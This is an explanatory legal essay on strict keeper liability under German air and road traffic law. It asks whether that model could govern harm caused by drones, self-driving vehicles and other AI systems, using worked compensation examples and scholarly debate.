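# Aircraft keeper liability under § 33 LuftVG as a model for AI liability

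## How German law makes an aircraft's keeper pay without fault

Under § 33 of the German Air Traffic Act (Luftverkehrsgesetz, LuftVG), the keeper of an aircraft must pay for deaths, injuries and property damage that result from an accident in its operation. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. The Act dates from 1922, and a similar rule, § 7 of the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG), applies to the keepers of cars. Lawyers interested in AI have taken up these rules because an AI system can also cause harm when nobody did anything wrong, and the law must then settle who bears the loss.

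Under German law, whoever suffers a misfortune bears its cost unless a legal rule shifts that cost to someone else. A lecture text from the Universität des Saarlandes expresses this starting point with an old maxim, "the loss lies where it falls." The general rule for shifting the cost is fault liability, which requires people to pay for harm they caused by intent or lack of due care (§ 823 of the Civil Code, Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB). Strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung) requires payment for harm arising from a permitted but dangerous activity, whether or not anyone was careless.

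An airline that flies over a town breaks no law, and the residents cannot stop it merely because aeroplanes sometimes crash. Zech (2013), in *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien*, distinguishes fault liability, which applies to conduct the law disapproves of, from strict liability, which applies when someone lawfully creates a danger that later leads to an injury. Zech justifies strict liability mainly on the ground that whoever profits from a dangerous activity should also bear its costs.

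That idea also explains who has to pay. The keeper (Halter) is the person who has control over a dangerous thing and uses it for their own benefit. A salaried pilot controls the aircraft in the air but flies it for the airline's benefit, so the airline is the keeper. The airline is also the keeper when it leases a jet from a bank for ten years, because the bank owns the jet and collects the rent but doesn't decide when or where it flies.

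### Why the list of strict liabilities is closed

Under German law's enumeration principle, strict liability exists only where a statute provides for it, and courts may not extend it by analogy to similar dangers. A leading statement of the principle is *Wassereinbruch durch Bruch einer gemeindlichen Wasserleitung* (1971), a decision about a burst municipal water pipe by the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest civil court.

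In November 1965 a municipal water main burst and flooded a timber merchant's premises. The city blamed a flaw in the pipe's material, which the manufacturer had found only afterwards, with precision instruments. A statute already imposed strict liability for installations that carry electricity or gas. The merchant's case closely resembled the cases it covered, and the court considered applying it by analogy. The court knew that ministry drafts of 1958, 1961 and 1967 had proposed more strict liabilities, and it accepted that the need for one covering water pipes had long been clear. It also conceded that without strict liability most victims of burst pipes would get no compensation, since careful inspection rarely reveals such flaws.

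The BGH still refused to extend strict liability to water. It reasoned that German law generally ties compensation to fault and that the legislature has made exceptions only for situations it has described in detail, including those in the road traffic and air traffic acts. The court saw no gap for judges to fill outside those situations, and held that a judge who added an exception would take over a task that the constitution reserves to the legislature. It also did not consider it arbitrary to treat gas and water differently, because gas and electricity are dangerous by their nature and water is less so. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide under § 836 BGB, which presumes fault but lets the defendant disprove it.

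The constitutional argument is decisive, but there are also two practical reasons for a closed list. First, people who must pay without having done anything wrong should at least be able to know this beforehand and buy insurance. Zech discusses the alternative, a general clause imposing strict liability for any "special danger", much as American law does for "abnormally dangerous" activities, and finds it hard to define the scope of such a clause with enough legal certainty. Second, a separate statute for each danger lets the legislature fit the defences, the maximum amounts and the group of protected people to that danger. The drawback, as Zech points out, is that a closed list leaves gaps for new technologies until the legislature reacts.

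### The elements of § 33, compared with the rule for cars

The core sentence of the aircraft rule makes the keeper liable if, in the operation of an aircraft, someone is killed or hurt or a thing is damaged "durch Unfall", by accident (*Luftverkehrsgesetz*, 1922, official text published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, as amended to August 2021). Each part of the sentence has a counterpart in § 7 StVG, though the two provisions do not always match.

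The aircraft listed in § 1 of the Act include aeroplanes, helicopters, airships, gliders, balloons, rescue parachutes and model aircraft. Unmanned aircraft also count, as do rockets while they are in the airspace. Liability without fault therefore applies to small aircraft as well as large ones, and a balloonist is a keeper in the same sense as an airline.

The harm must arise from the aircraft's operation, meaning its use as an aircraft. Operation includes flight and the roll along the runway after touchdown. The car rule has the same requirement, and in both statutes it replaces fault as the link between the keeper and the harm. The victim has to prove this link and the damage, but not a technical defect or a pilot's mistake.

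The aircraft rule expressly requires an *accident*. Lawyers usually take this to mean a sudden event, which excludes the slow effects of years of aircraft noise. § 7 StVG uses the word only in the defence, not in the basic rule, but this makes little difference to a collision.

Both rules cover only death, injury and property damage. If police close the street around a crash site, a shopkeeper whose shop is undamaged cannot claim for the lost trade under either rule. Within the limits, compensation for an aircraft accident is fairly full. It covers medical costs, lost earnings, pain and suffering, and the maintenance the deceased would have owed to dependants, including a child conceived but not yet born. Close relatives may also claim compensation for their grief.

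§ 33 makes the "Halter" (keeper) liable but does not define the term, and neither does § 7 StVG. The same test, control plus benefit, determines who the keeper is under both provisions. Elsewhere, the Air Traffic Act distinguishes the keeper from the owner. Entry in the German aircraft register depends mainly on who owns the aircraft, but the keeper must insure it against liability.

*Use without the keeper's knowledge.* If someone uses the aircraft without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable in the keeper's place. The keeper remains liable as well if their own carelessness made the use possible, such as by leaving a light aircraft unlocked with the key inside. The keeper cannot shift liability to the user if the user is an employee hired to operate the aircraft or someone to whom the keeper handed it over. The keeper is therefore liable even if a charter customer ignores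 every instruction. The rule for cars has the same three steps.

If a victim's own carelessness helped cause the harm (contributory fault), § 254 BGB reduces the compensation, in an extreme case to nothing. When the claim is for a damaged object, the carelessness of whoever had control of it counts against the owner. For example, if a borrower carelessly parks a van on a taxiway and an aircraft hits it, the van's owner will recover only part of the loss. Car law has a parallel rule.

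The victim must report the accident to the keeper within three months of learning of the damage and of who is liable. Otherwise the claim is lost, unless the delay was not the victim's fault or the keeper heard of the accident in some other way. The keeper's liability under § 33 is capped, but fault liability also applies, so a victim who can prove carelessness may claim more than the cap.

The most important difference between the two statutes is that § 33 has no defence of force majeure. The keeper of a car escapes liability by proving force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that could not be averted. Until a reform in 2002, car keepers also had an easier defence, the "unavoidable event", which already appeared in the Motor Vehicle Act of 1909, the forerunner of today's Road Traffic Act. The keeper of an aircraft has neither defence. Force majeure has to come from outside, so neither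 failed brakes in a car nor a failed engine in an aircraft excuses the keeper. The rules differ for events such as a freak storm or a landslide, for which the aircraft keeper is liable and the car keeper is not.

In January 1912, before the Act, the German Imperial Court (Reichsgericht) rejected a claim by a man who had come to watch an anchored airship. According to the summary in the University of Texas' *Tort Law* collection, the owner had anchored it after a forced landing, but an exceptional storm tore it away and the anchor chain injured the man. The court held that liability for airships depended on fault alone, that the owner had prepared the flight, anchored the ship and cordoned it off with proper care, and that the storm was an act of God. Under § 33, the owner's care would be irrelevant and the storm would be no defence. This is why the BGH's *Luftfahrzeughalterhaftung* (2016),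 repeating a phrase from an earlier decision, calls the liability of aircraft keepers the "strengste Gefährdungshaftung des deutschen Rechts", the strictest strict liability in German law.

### From a new means of transport to the uninvolved victim

The legislature only later explained this severity by the helplessness of people on the ground. The index of the Reichstagsprotokolle, the printed proceedings of the German parliament, lists a debate from before 1922 on an imperial-era aviation bill, in which members weighed fault against strict liability and discussed compulsory insurance. In 1921, the government's second draft of an air traffic act deliberately included people who voluntarily exposed themselves to the danger, such as passengers and helpers on the airfield, whom an earlier draft had left unprotected. The government explained that these people were helping a new means of transport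 to develop, which was in the public interest.

So the first version of the rule served both strangers whom an aircraft might fall on and the volunteers without whom there would be no aviation. Aircraft were already known in 1921, but the government still described them as new and regarded generous liability as a way of promoting them. This history does not fit easily with Zech's account, in which the old strict liabilities for railways, cars and aircraft concerned technologies, and therefore risks, that were already familiar when the statutes were introduced.

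Later laws narrowed this strict liability. An amendment of January 1943 limited it to people and things not carried in the aircraft, and passengers have since had to rely on separate provisions about carriage. The keeper of a car, by contrast, is strictly liable to passengers too. A statute of July 1957 required trainee pilots to prove fault, on the ground that they knowingly take on the dangers of flying and cannot fairly ask for strict liability.

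The courts have excluded more claimants than the text of § 33 does. In October 1990 the BGH decided the case of a gliding club helper who was severely injured while running alongside a landing glider to steady it by the wing. The helper was neither a passenger nor a trainee, and nothing in the wording of § 33 excluded the claim. The court still dismissed it, holding that the rule generally protects only those who took no part in the operation of the aircraft.

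The judgment of 8 November 2016 settled whether this also applied to commercial aviation and to companies. On the morning of 24 January 2005, a Boeing 747-200 was approaching a German airport as it began to snow. Airport staff measured the runway several times and passed the results to the air traffic controller, who told the crew at 5.50 that braking was still good but might get worse. At 5.56 an airport employee rated the runway "medium" and added that it was rather slippery in places. At 5.59 the controller reported "medium at all parts" to the crew and then cleared them to land. The aircraft touched down in the correct zone but came to rest on the grass 75 metres beyond the paved area at the end of the runway. On the way it destroyed parts of the instrument landing system, the radio equipment that guides aircraft down in poor visibility. The air traffic control company, which said that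 it owned the equipment, sued the aircraft's keeper.

The company lost in all three courts. The BGH agreed that the wording of § 33 covered the case but read the provision more narrowly in light of its purpose, a technique German lawyers call teleological reduction. It reasoned that the company had taken part in the operation because its controller had directly influenced the landing. The company had also voluntarily, though not carelessly, placed its equipment behind the runway and so exposed it to a danger that outsiders do not face in the same way. The court rejected the objections, holding it irrelevant that the claimant was a company with damaged property rather than an injured person, that nobody from the company had touched the aircraft, that the law required the company to provide air traffic control, or that the equipment may have served landings from the opposite direction.

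The 1921 draft was the harder obstacle because it deliberately protected people who accept the risk. The court answered that the reason for protecting them had lapsed, since aviation is no longer a new means of transport and needs no special promotion. In the court's view, the amendments of 1943 and 1957 showed that the legislature had given up the idea of unlimited protection, and a later government bill had mentioned the limit to "völlig unbeteiligte Opfer" (completely uninvolved victims) without proposing to change it. The court held that the harsher treatment of aircraft keepers can still be explained by the fact that people harmed by an aircraft are even less involved in the traffic than the victims of trains and cars.

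Theissen and Pogrzeba (2017), in *Anmerkung zum Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs vom 8. November 2016*, a case note in the German Journal of Air and Space Law, welcome the clarification but find this treatment of the legislative history unconvincing. They argue that the legislature saw the problem of unlimited protection and decided to exempt only trainee pilots, so using that narrow exception to justify further ones contradicts that decision. They also doubt that Parliament's silence proves much, and question whether Parliament must act each time a court restricts a statute in a way it never intended.

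The critics seem to have the better argument about the 1957 amendment. A legislature that wanted to exclude everyone involved in flying could have said so, as it did for cars in § 8 No. 2 StVG, which denies strict liability to people who were active in the operation of the vehicle. The court's argument from the purpose of the rule is stronger, although that purpose is a modern one that has replaced the reason given in 1921. The judgment also looks somewhat lopsided beside the decision on the burst water main, because judges may exclude people whom the wording of the statute protects but may not add a danger to the list, even where they see the need.

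The scope of the restriction is uncertain. The phrase "took no part at all" seems to exclude even someone who played a trivial part, whereas the courts distinguish by degree of involvement when they apply the exception for cars. Yet the BGH also called the controller's influence "maßgeblich" (decisive), which could mean that a minor role would not have been enough. Theissen and Pogrzeba ask what would happen if the aircraft had hit a controller in the airport car park before the start of a shift, or the airport operator's property well away from the runways. The judgment does not clearly settle either case.

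Claimants whom strict liability does not cover must rely on fault liability. Against an airline, they usually sue under § 831 BGB, which makes an employer liable for harm done by its staff unless it proves that it chose and supervised them with care. Airlines can often prove this, as the keeper of the Boeing did. The injured business must then turn to its own insurance policy, which commonly has a large deductible in this industry.

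## Drones and self-driving cars under the existing keeper rules

§ 33 protects uninvolved victims such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery drone, even if nobody was steering it. Besides model aircraft, § 1 of the Air Traffic Act covers unmanned craft flown for purposes other than sport or leisure. The text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz includes the control station in the definition of these craft. A parcel company therefore can't easily argue that a wrong command from its ground computer came from outside the aircraft.

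Gerhard Wagner, a German professor of private law, holds that § 33 also covers drones that fly themselves, and cites Christoph Schäfer for this view. The wording supports them, since the basic rule requires harm from the operation of an aircraft and does not mention a pilot. The keeper is therefore liable in the same way when software does the flying. Hänsenberger (2017) likewise concludes that under Swiss law the keeper is liable whether or not the drone was flying autonomously. Hänsenberger sees a more practical problem in that victims may be unable to find out who keeps a small drone, and recommends a duty to register and identify drones. Since the end of 2020, EU rules have required most drone operators to register.

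Once the victim has found the keeper, the claim does not depend on why the software failed, whether a sensor misread the height or an image recognition program misclassified a wet road as a river. This helps the victim considerably when the software has learned its behaviour from data, because even its developer may struggle to explain a particular decision.

*Wilder Westen nach der Rücknahme der KI-Haftungsrichtlinie* (Meyer and Krumm 2025), a talk by two lawyers from a Cologne firm, lists four accidents with delivery drones. In September 2022 and August 2025, a drone made an emergency landing on a power line. In December 2024, one crashed after measuring its altitude wrongly, and in May 2025, one autonomously began an emergency landing in a residential area. The list gives only a month and a few words for each accident, without place or operator, so it illustrates what can go wrong but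 not how often. Under § 33, an electricity company could claim for its broken line without knowing why the drone came down there.

### A delivery drone lands in a residential street

Suppose a parcel company's 25 kg drone detects that its battery is failing and looks for a place to land. It wrongly classifies a residential street as empty, comes down there, injures two pedestrians and damages a parked car. The first pedestrian will never work again and has losses of €800,000, including treatment, lost earnings and pain and suffering. The second has losses of €150,000, and repairing the car costs €20,000.

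The parcel company is the keeper, since it decides when and where the drone flies and earns money from the deliveries. It remains the keeper even if it bought the flight software from another firm. Although the software chose to land, the collision was still an accident because it was sudden and nobody intended it. Section 33 covers both injury and property damage, and neither the pedestrians nor the car's owner had anything to do with the flight.

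The outcome would be less certain for a customer waiting for the parcel. In 2016 the BGH rejected the air traffic control company's claim because its controller had directly influenced the landing. A customer who has only placed an order has no such influence, but one who lays out a landing mat and waves the drone in is closer to the gliding club helper whose claim failed in 1990.

Two caps limit the compensation victims can receive. The overall cap rises with the weight of the aircraft. An amendment to § 37 of the Act, printed in a Bundestag document, set it at 750,000 units of account per accident for aircraft under 500 kg, and Meyer and Krumm give the same figure for 2025. The unit is the International Monetary Fund's special drawing right, whose value in euros changes daily. At a rate of €1.20, for example, the cap is €900,000. The second cap, also in § 37, limits compensation for each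 person killed or injured to €600,000, or to €36,000 a year if the keeper pays an annuity.

In the example, the cap per person applies first. The first pedestrian receives €600,000, the second €150,000 and the car's owner €20,000. These sums total €770,000, which is below the overall cap, so only the first pedestrian is left with uncompensated losses, of €200,000. If the second pedestrian had suffered equally serious injuries, the three claims would total €1.22 million even after the cap per person. The company would then owe only €900,000 in total, and each claimant would receive less.

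Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that the keeper can pay compensation. The policy must cover death, injury and property damage outside the aircraft, and the Act leaves the government to set the minimum sum insured by ordinance. Without insurance, strict liability would be of little use against a drone start-up with few assets.

The first pedestrian needs another legal basis to claim the missing €200,000. Meyer and Krumm name three possible defendants under § 823(1) BGB: the remote pilot, the keeper and the manufacturer, each of whom has a duty to guard against dangers they create. The pedestrian would have to prove a breach of that duty, for instance that the company launched a drone despite earlier battery warnings. A report by the accident investigators may help. The pedestrian could also claim under § 823(2) BGB if the defendant broke a law intended to protect people like the victim.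 Meyer and Krumm think the duties of care in the EU's AI Act could qualify, but they noted in 2025 that the specific requirements for aviation were still missing.

Product liability requires a defect but not carelessness. The German act described by Meyer and Krumm caps the manufacturer's liability for personal injury at €85 million, far more than the pedestrian needs, and makes the owner bear the first €500 of property damage. New EU rules, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, remove both the cap and the €500 deductible and make defects easier to prove.

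Meyer and Krumm conclude that there is no gap in liability after the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Their conclusion is convincing for losses below the caps, but less so for the first pedestrian, who must now explain what went wrong inside the drone or the company. The directive would have made such fault claims easier to prove if the AI system was high-risk.

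### The same accident with a self-driving car

If a driverless delivery van causes the same harm in the same street, its keeper is liable without fault under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), like the keeper of any other car. Parliament has amended the Act twice to permit automated driving, and both times it kept this rule and added new duties alongside it.

The 2017 amendment permitted systems that steer the car in certain situations while a person remains ready to take over. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, classes these systems as Level 3 on the car industry's scale from 0 to 5. Whoever activates the system legally remains the driver. The driver may look away from the road, but must take over immediately if the system signals this or if the conditions for using it are obviously no longer met. After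 an accident, the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves sufficient care. The victim can therefore often claim from the driver as well as the keeper.

The 2021 amendment permitted driverless cars (Level 4) within operating areas approved by the authorities. A technical supervisor, who must be human, takes over some of the driver's tasks remotely. Under the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909, as amended to May 2026), the supervisor need not watch the vehicle constantly. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in a safe place and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor assesses and may approve. The supervisor must also switch off the autonomous driving function when the system signals that this is necessary. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor if it would endanger people.

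The keeper has to maintain the systems needed for autonomous driving, ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, and store data about the van's operation. A keeper who neglects maintenance may also be liable for fault, without a cap. The supervisor is liable only if the victim proves carelessness, because the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages do not extend the presumption of fault against drivers to this new role. The victim therefore loses a convenient second defendant when there is no driver. Since the keeper has to pay anyway, this matters mainly when the keeper has a defence or the damage exceeds the cap.

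The 2021 reform broadened strict liability in one respect. Vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h are normally exempt from § 7, so the keeper of a slow construction machine is liable only for fault. Under § 8 StVG, this exemption no longer applies to autonomous vehicles while they are driving themselves. The keeper of a driverless shuttle that moves at little more than walking pace is therefore strictly liable, although the keeper of a similar vehicle with a driver is not. Parliament seems to have regarded the absence of a driver as a source of danger in its own right.

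Parliament also doubled the caps for automated driving:

| | Drone under 500 kg | Ordinary car | Car with automated or autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries, per accident | 750,000 special drawing rights, including property damage | €5 million | €10 million |
| Property damage, per accident | Included in the sum above | €1 million | €2 million |
| Cap per person | €600,000 | None | None |
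| Force majeure as a defence | No | Yes | Yes |

The first pedestrian would therefore receive the full €800,000 from the van's keeper, and the other two victims would also recover everything. The higher caps apply to a Level 3 car only if the use of the automated function caused the damage, whereas they apply to a driverless van whenever the damage occurred while the autonomous function was operating. This difference matters only when injuries cost more than €5 million or property damage more than €1 million, but a victim might then have to argue about the software.

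These rules have applied to few vehicles so far. In April 2026 the federal motor transport authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit, although it had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or 4 functions. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they were dropping their Level 3 systems, citing high costs and weak demand. The government's 2021 bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, was based on the assumption that private citizens would not keep autonomous vehicles for the foreseeable future. The typical keeper is thus a transport company, like the parcel company with its drone.

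### When the keeper has a defence

The van's keeper, unlike the drone's, can escape liability by proving force majeure, but a software error will rarely qualify. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages say that technical defects and errors of the automatic system are generally not force majeure, because they belong to the risk of operating the vehicle. A low sun that blinds the van's camera should not qualify either, because it is hardly extraordinary, even though it comes from outside the vehicle.

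In most accidents caused by software, the caps will matter more to the victim than the force majeure defence. Under the aircraft rule, the two pedestrians can claim even if a natural disaster caused the accident, but the cap may leave a badly injured person with too little. The car rule allows the force majeure defence but has a much higher cap. It is hard to see why somebody who needs lifelong care should receive less because they were injured by a drone rather than a car, especially as the BGH justifies the severity of § 33 by the helplessness of people on the ground.

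The owner of the parked car faces another obstacle if a van causes the damage, because the old defence of the unavoidable event still exists between the keepers of two motor vehicles. § 17 StVG excludes liability if the accident was unavoidable and did not result from a defect in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment. An error in the driving software would probably count as such a failure, so the owner in the example would be paid. The outcome is less clear if a child runs into the road and the van, working perfectly, swerves into the parked car. Under the statute, an event is unavoidable only if both keeper and driver took every care that the circumstances required. The statute does not specify whose care replaces the driver's when there is no driver, or whether a court should compare the software with an excellent human driver or with the best software available.

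Hacking is one of the few situations in which even the keeper of an aircraft might avoid paying. If an attacker takes control of the drone or the van, the keeper may invoke the exception for use without the keeper's knowledge. The keeper would then remain liable only if its own poor security had made the attack possible. The victim would again have to prove carelessness, and the hacker may be impossible to find.

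### Who bears the cost in the end

A person injured by the van can claim directly from the keeper's liability insurer, as German law allows for all victims of motor accidents. A person injured by the drone normally has such a direct claim only if the keeper is insolvent or has disappeared, so they usually have to claim against the parcel company first.

After paying the victim, the motor insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that this recourse is often slow and often fails, because insurers find it difficult to prove a software error and have limited access to the system's data. An insurer seeking recourse has to investigate the software, which strict liability spares the victim from doing.

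The Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store data whenever there is an accident or a near miss, including the vehicle's position and speed, the software version, the weather and any commands sent from outside. Third parties may demand these data if they need them to pursue, settle or resist claims arising from an accident covered by § 7. The data can show that the van was travelling at 30 km/h and did not brake. They are less likely to show why it failed to recognise two people in front of it, which an insurer would need to know to prove a defect.

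The research service nevertheless expects manufacturers to bear a growing share of the costs. Their share may grow once defects become easier to prove. Until then, insurers will often have to pay for damage caused by faulty software and pass the cost on to keepers through their premiums, even though keepers can do little to improve the software.

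## Extending keeper liability to operators of other AI systems

A robot that scrubs the floor of a railway station is neither an aircraft nor a road vehicle, so no keeper liability applies when it knocks someone over. The victim must prove that someone was careless or that the robot was defective. Because courts may not create new forms of strict liability, only a new statute could make the robot's operator pay without fault.

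### Who has proposed such a statute

Zech's *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* surveys six proposals to make those who use or operate autonomous systems strictly liable, but connects none of them specifically with the aircraft rule. The earliest is in a 2001 book on robotics by Christaller and others. Zech describes only one, made by Schulz in 2015, as a liability of the "Halter" (keeper). That word points to keeper liability in general, since the aircraft rule and the car rule both use it. Gless and Janal called for operator liability in 2016, in an article about automated driving, where the Road Traffic Act is the obvious starting point. Horner and Kaulartz, and separately Schirmer, proposed strict liability for users or operators in the same year, as did Riehm and Meier a little later. Zech does not trace these last three proposals to a particular statute.

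In 2013, Zech drafted a liability rule for all new technologies. The article mentions § 33 LuftVG among the traditional strict liabilities but takes its model from patent law. The commercial user of a new technology would have to pay for harm to life, body and property until 20 years after the technology became publicly known. This period matches the maximum term of a patent and is meant to keep risk and profit in parallel. Consumers would not be liable, because they gain little from the innovation and have little influence on its risks. The rule thus differs greatly from keeper liability, which applies to the keeper of a family car or a hobby pilot's glider as well as to an airline.

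Meik Thöne takes the opposite view in a 2020 book. Thöne would keep fault liability for most autonomous systems and spell out duties for the people behind them, such as maintaining the systems, protecting them against outside interference and providing a safe mode. For cars, however, Thöne would retain keeper liability. In a review of the book, *Thöne, Meik, Autonome Systeme und deliktische Haftung*, Armbrüster (2020) regards this exception as the book's most serious weakness because Thöne abandons fault liability in what is probably its most important application.

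Armbrüster defends the combination of keeper liability and compulsory insurance used for road traffic, and suggests that it might also suit autonomous transport systems such as drones. Drone keepers are already strictly liable under § 33. The car model would add better insurance protection, including a fund that pays when the person liable has no insurance. In practice, though, a victim has to find the right insurer. Number plates make this possible for cars, but the keepers of most other autonomous systems would first have to register them.

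### Zech's argument from incentives

Under fault liability, a court decides after the accident how much care the operator should have taken. It can only set the right standard if it knows how dangerous the system was and what each precaution would have achieved. Zech argues that courts, legislators and public authorities rarely know this about a technology still under development. The developers and operators know more. Judges also know that an accident happened when they assess what the operator could have foreseen, so they may overestimate the risk that was visible at the time. Operators then find it hard to predict what courts will demand of them.

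Strict liability makes this knowledge less important for the court. The operator pays for the harm in any case, so it has to use its own information to weigh that harm against the benefit beforehand.

Suppose a cleaning firm saves €10,000 a year by running a robot in a station at night. Making the robot slow down near people costs €1,000 in lost time. Even then, each year carries a 2% chance of an accident costing €200,000, an expected harm of €4,000. An extra sensor would cost another €2,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.5%, lowering the expected harm to €1,000. Courts require robots to slow down but do not know about the sensor.

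| Per year | Slowing down only | Slowing down and sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Cost of precautions | €1,000 | €3,000 |
| Expected harm to others | €4,000 | €1,000 |
| Firm's gain under fault liability | €9,000 | €7,000 |
| Firm's gain under strict liability | €5,000 | €6,000 |

Under strict liability the firm buys the sensor, because spending €2,000 saves it €3,000 in expected compensation. It does not buy the sensor under fault liability, because the court does not have the figures that would have led it to require one.

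The firm must also decide how much to use the robot. Daytime cleaning would bring in another €3,000, but with crowds in the station it would add €5,000 of expected harm even if the firm took both precautions. A careful firm that is liable only for fault will run the robot anyway, since passers-by bear the €5,000, while a strictly liable firm will wait until the station is empty. Economists call how much the robot is used the level of activity, as distinct from the level of care, and Zech sees strict liability's effect on the level of activity as one of its main advantages.

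Safer design also becomes worth paying for. If a manufacturer offers a robot that reduces the daytime harm to €1,000, daytime cleaning will earn the firm €2,000, and it can pay up to that much more each year for the new model. Zech relies on such contracts to pass the incentive from operators to the people who can change the machine. These contracts will do so only if buyers can tell which robot is safer, which is doubtful for software that its developer updates every few weeks.

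A firm with few assets may also ignore the calculation, since it can become insolvent after the first serious accident. Zech therefore wants either compulsory insurance, as for cars, or an obligation to prove sufficient financial cover, as German law provides for certain environmental and genetic engineering risks.

Courts might reach the same result by demanding more and more care, since almost any strict liability could, as Armbrüster observes, be recast as a breach of duty if the duty were stretched far enough. Zech's 2013 article explains why this is a poor substitute. Someone whose rights are threatened by a breach of duty can ask a court to prohibit the conduct, so a standard of care that nobody can meet would amount to a ban, whereas strict liability leaves the activity lawful.

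Armbrüster supports keeper liability but agrees with Thöne that economic analysis offers no compelling reason for strict liability. Armbrüster relies instead on the protection of victims, asking why people injured by other autonomous systems should have to deal with the question of blame when victims of car accidents do not. This argument seems stronger in the case of a single injured pedestrian, but Zech's better explains why the law should treat new technologies differently from old ones.

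### Deterrence, unforeseeable risks and untraceable causes

Critics fear that strict liability will deter innovation. Zech replies that it forbids nothing and lets the operator decide whether to use the technology. Without strict liability, a state that does not understand a risk might have to prohibit the technology. To avoid unnecessary deterrence, the statute should define clearly who is liable and for what, and should cap compensation so that insurers can calculate the risk.

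A cap is meant to make liability bearable for operators, but it also weakens their incentive to prevent harm. If a robot has a 0.1% chance each year of causing €2 million of harm to one person, the expected harm is €2,000 a year. With liability capped at €600,000, as in the aircraft rule, the operator's expected liability is only €600. Zech's argument works better for frequent, moderate accidents than for rare disasters.

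Other economists of law, including Schäfer and Ott, doubt that liability can influence anyone's behaviour if the risk was unknowable when they acted. Zech answers that knowledge of risk is a matter of degree. The first users of a new technology may not know what will go wrong, but they know that nobody has much experience with it. They can wait, start small or pay for research. This answer is convincing for a hospital considering an untested learning system, but less so for a component long considered harmless, as asbestos once was, because its users see no reason to investigate.

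Keeper liability is harder to apply to networked systems, because even under strict liability the victim must identify the system that caused the harm. For example, a delivery robot may swerve into a cyclist because another company's robot sent it a false position. Zech points out that the operator of the robot that hit the cyclist would then pay, while the company that carelessly supplied the false data would escape liability and have little reason to improve. In other cases, nobody could identify a responsible system, and the cyclist would receive no compensation.

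Zech proposes a statutory accident insurance for AI, modelled on Germany's insurance for workplace accidents. Victims would not have to identify a liable person, but only show that a digital system of an insured type was an essential cause of the harm. Manufacturers and professional operators would finance the scheme through contributions graded by risk, with surcharges for certain kinds of misconduct. The insurer could recover its payments from a careless company, and would be better placed than a victim to argue with that company about its software. It could also collect accident data and issue safety rules, as the institutions that insure workers do.

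Borges has objected that replacing liability with insurance may remove the incentive to be careful. Surcharges and recourse reduce this problem, but recourse brings back the question of who caused what. The scheme would also need a workable definition of an AI accident. If almost every machine contains learning software, the insurance could cover a large share of all accidents.

Zech therefore treats it as a long-term option. In the short term, courts should adapt duties of care and the burden of proof. In the medium term, Parliament should consider strict liability for clearly defined digital systems. The essay preceded Zech's expert opinion for the 73rd German Jurists' Forum (Deutscher Juristentag), a congress where lawyers debate and vote on legal reforms. The opinion addressed whether decisions by digital autonomous systems call for new rules on responsibility and liability.

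### Is autonomy a special danger?

Gerhard Wagner accepts that § 33 covers self-flying drones but denies that autonomy alone justifies strict liability. A lawnmower's danger comes from its blades, whether a person or a program steers it, and Parliament has not considered that danger great enough to make gardeners strictly liable.

Zech (2020) attributes new risks to robotics, learning and networking in *Risiken digitaler Systeme*, a longer version of the opinion's technical chapter. Traditional software gives information to a person, who decides what to do. A robot acts on its own output, so a wrong calculation can injure someone without a human decision in between. A learning system's behaviour depends partly on its training, which makes it harder to predict and explain. Networked machines can receive misleading data from other machines or be attacked from outside.

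All of this can apply to the mower. A gardener who sees a child will usually stop, while a robot may mow when nobody is watching and mistake a small shoe for a leaf. Automation therefore changes how likely the blades are to hit a foot and how many people could prevent it, even though the blades are the same.

Wagner's example still raises a difficulty, because robot mowers may injure fewer people than ordinary ones. If they do, strict liability for robots alone will make the safer machine more expensive and may push some buyers back to the more dangerous one. Zech's calculation assumes that the alternative to using the robot is harmless, but here the alternative is an ordinary mower, which can also injure people.

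Zech's 2013 article counts great uncertainty about a risk as a special danger, alongside a high probability of harm (as in road traffic) and very severe harm (as in nuclear power). Germany introduced strict liability for genetic engineering partly because nobody could assess its risks reliably. Such uncertainty could justify strict liability for a new learning robot even if the robot later turns out to be safe, but it diminishes with experience. Robot mowers have been on sale for decades, so whether strict liability should apply to them should depend on accident figures. Wagner argues persuasively against a rule for autonomy in general, and Zech for a rule limited to particular systems and perhaps to a period of years. Parliament has already adopted a similarly narrow rule by making the keepers of slow driverless vehicles strictly liable while exempting most other slow vehicles.

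### A cleaning robot, a medical program and a software agent

If Parliament copied § 33 and replaced "aircraft" with "AI system", the provision would apply most easily to the cleaning robot. If the robot failed to recognise a woman kneeling to tie her shoe, knocked her over and crushed her laptop, the provision would cover both the injury and the laptop, because the robot was in operation and the collision was sudden. If she had instead developed a rash after months of exposure to a badly dosed cleaning fluid, there would be no accident in the usual sense.

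The keeper is probably the cleaning firm, which decides when and where the robot works and earns money from it. The station's owner also benefits from clean floors but does not control the robot. The manufacturer would probably be the keeper instead if it retained the robot, chose its routes from a control room and charged the station by the square metre.

The woman took no part in the robot's operation, so the limit to uninvolved victims does not affect her. A cleaner who works beside the robot and lifts it over a step would, like the gliding club helper, have no claim under the copied rule. Even a commuter who presses the emergency button and is hit as the robot turns might have no claim if courts read "completely uninvolved" literally. That would be odd, since the commuter was trying to prevent the accident.

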